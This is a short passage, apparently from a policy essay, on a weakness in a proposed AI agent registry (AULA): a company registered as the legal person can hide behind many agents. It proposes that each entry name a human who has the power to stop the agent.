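A more basic problem is that a "legal person" can be a company, so the heater company could register all forty agents in its own name. A customer who traced the relisting would then find the same $100,000. A legislature that adopted AULA could also require each entry to name a human and state what that person has the power to stop. The registry could show how many companies had named the same person, which would expose anyone who was lending their name to many companies.
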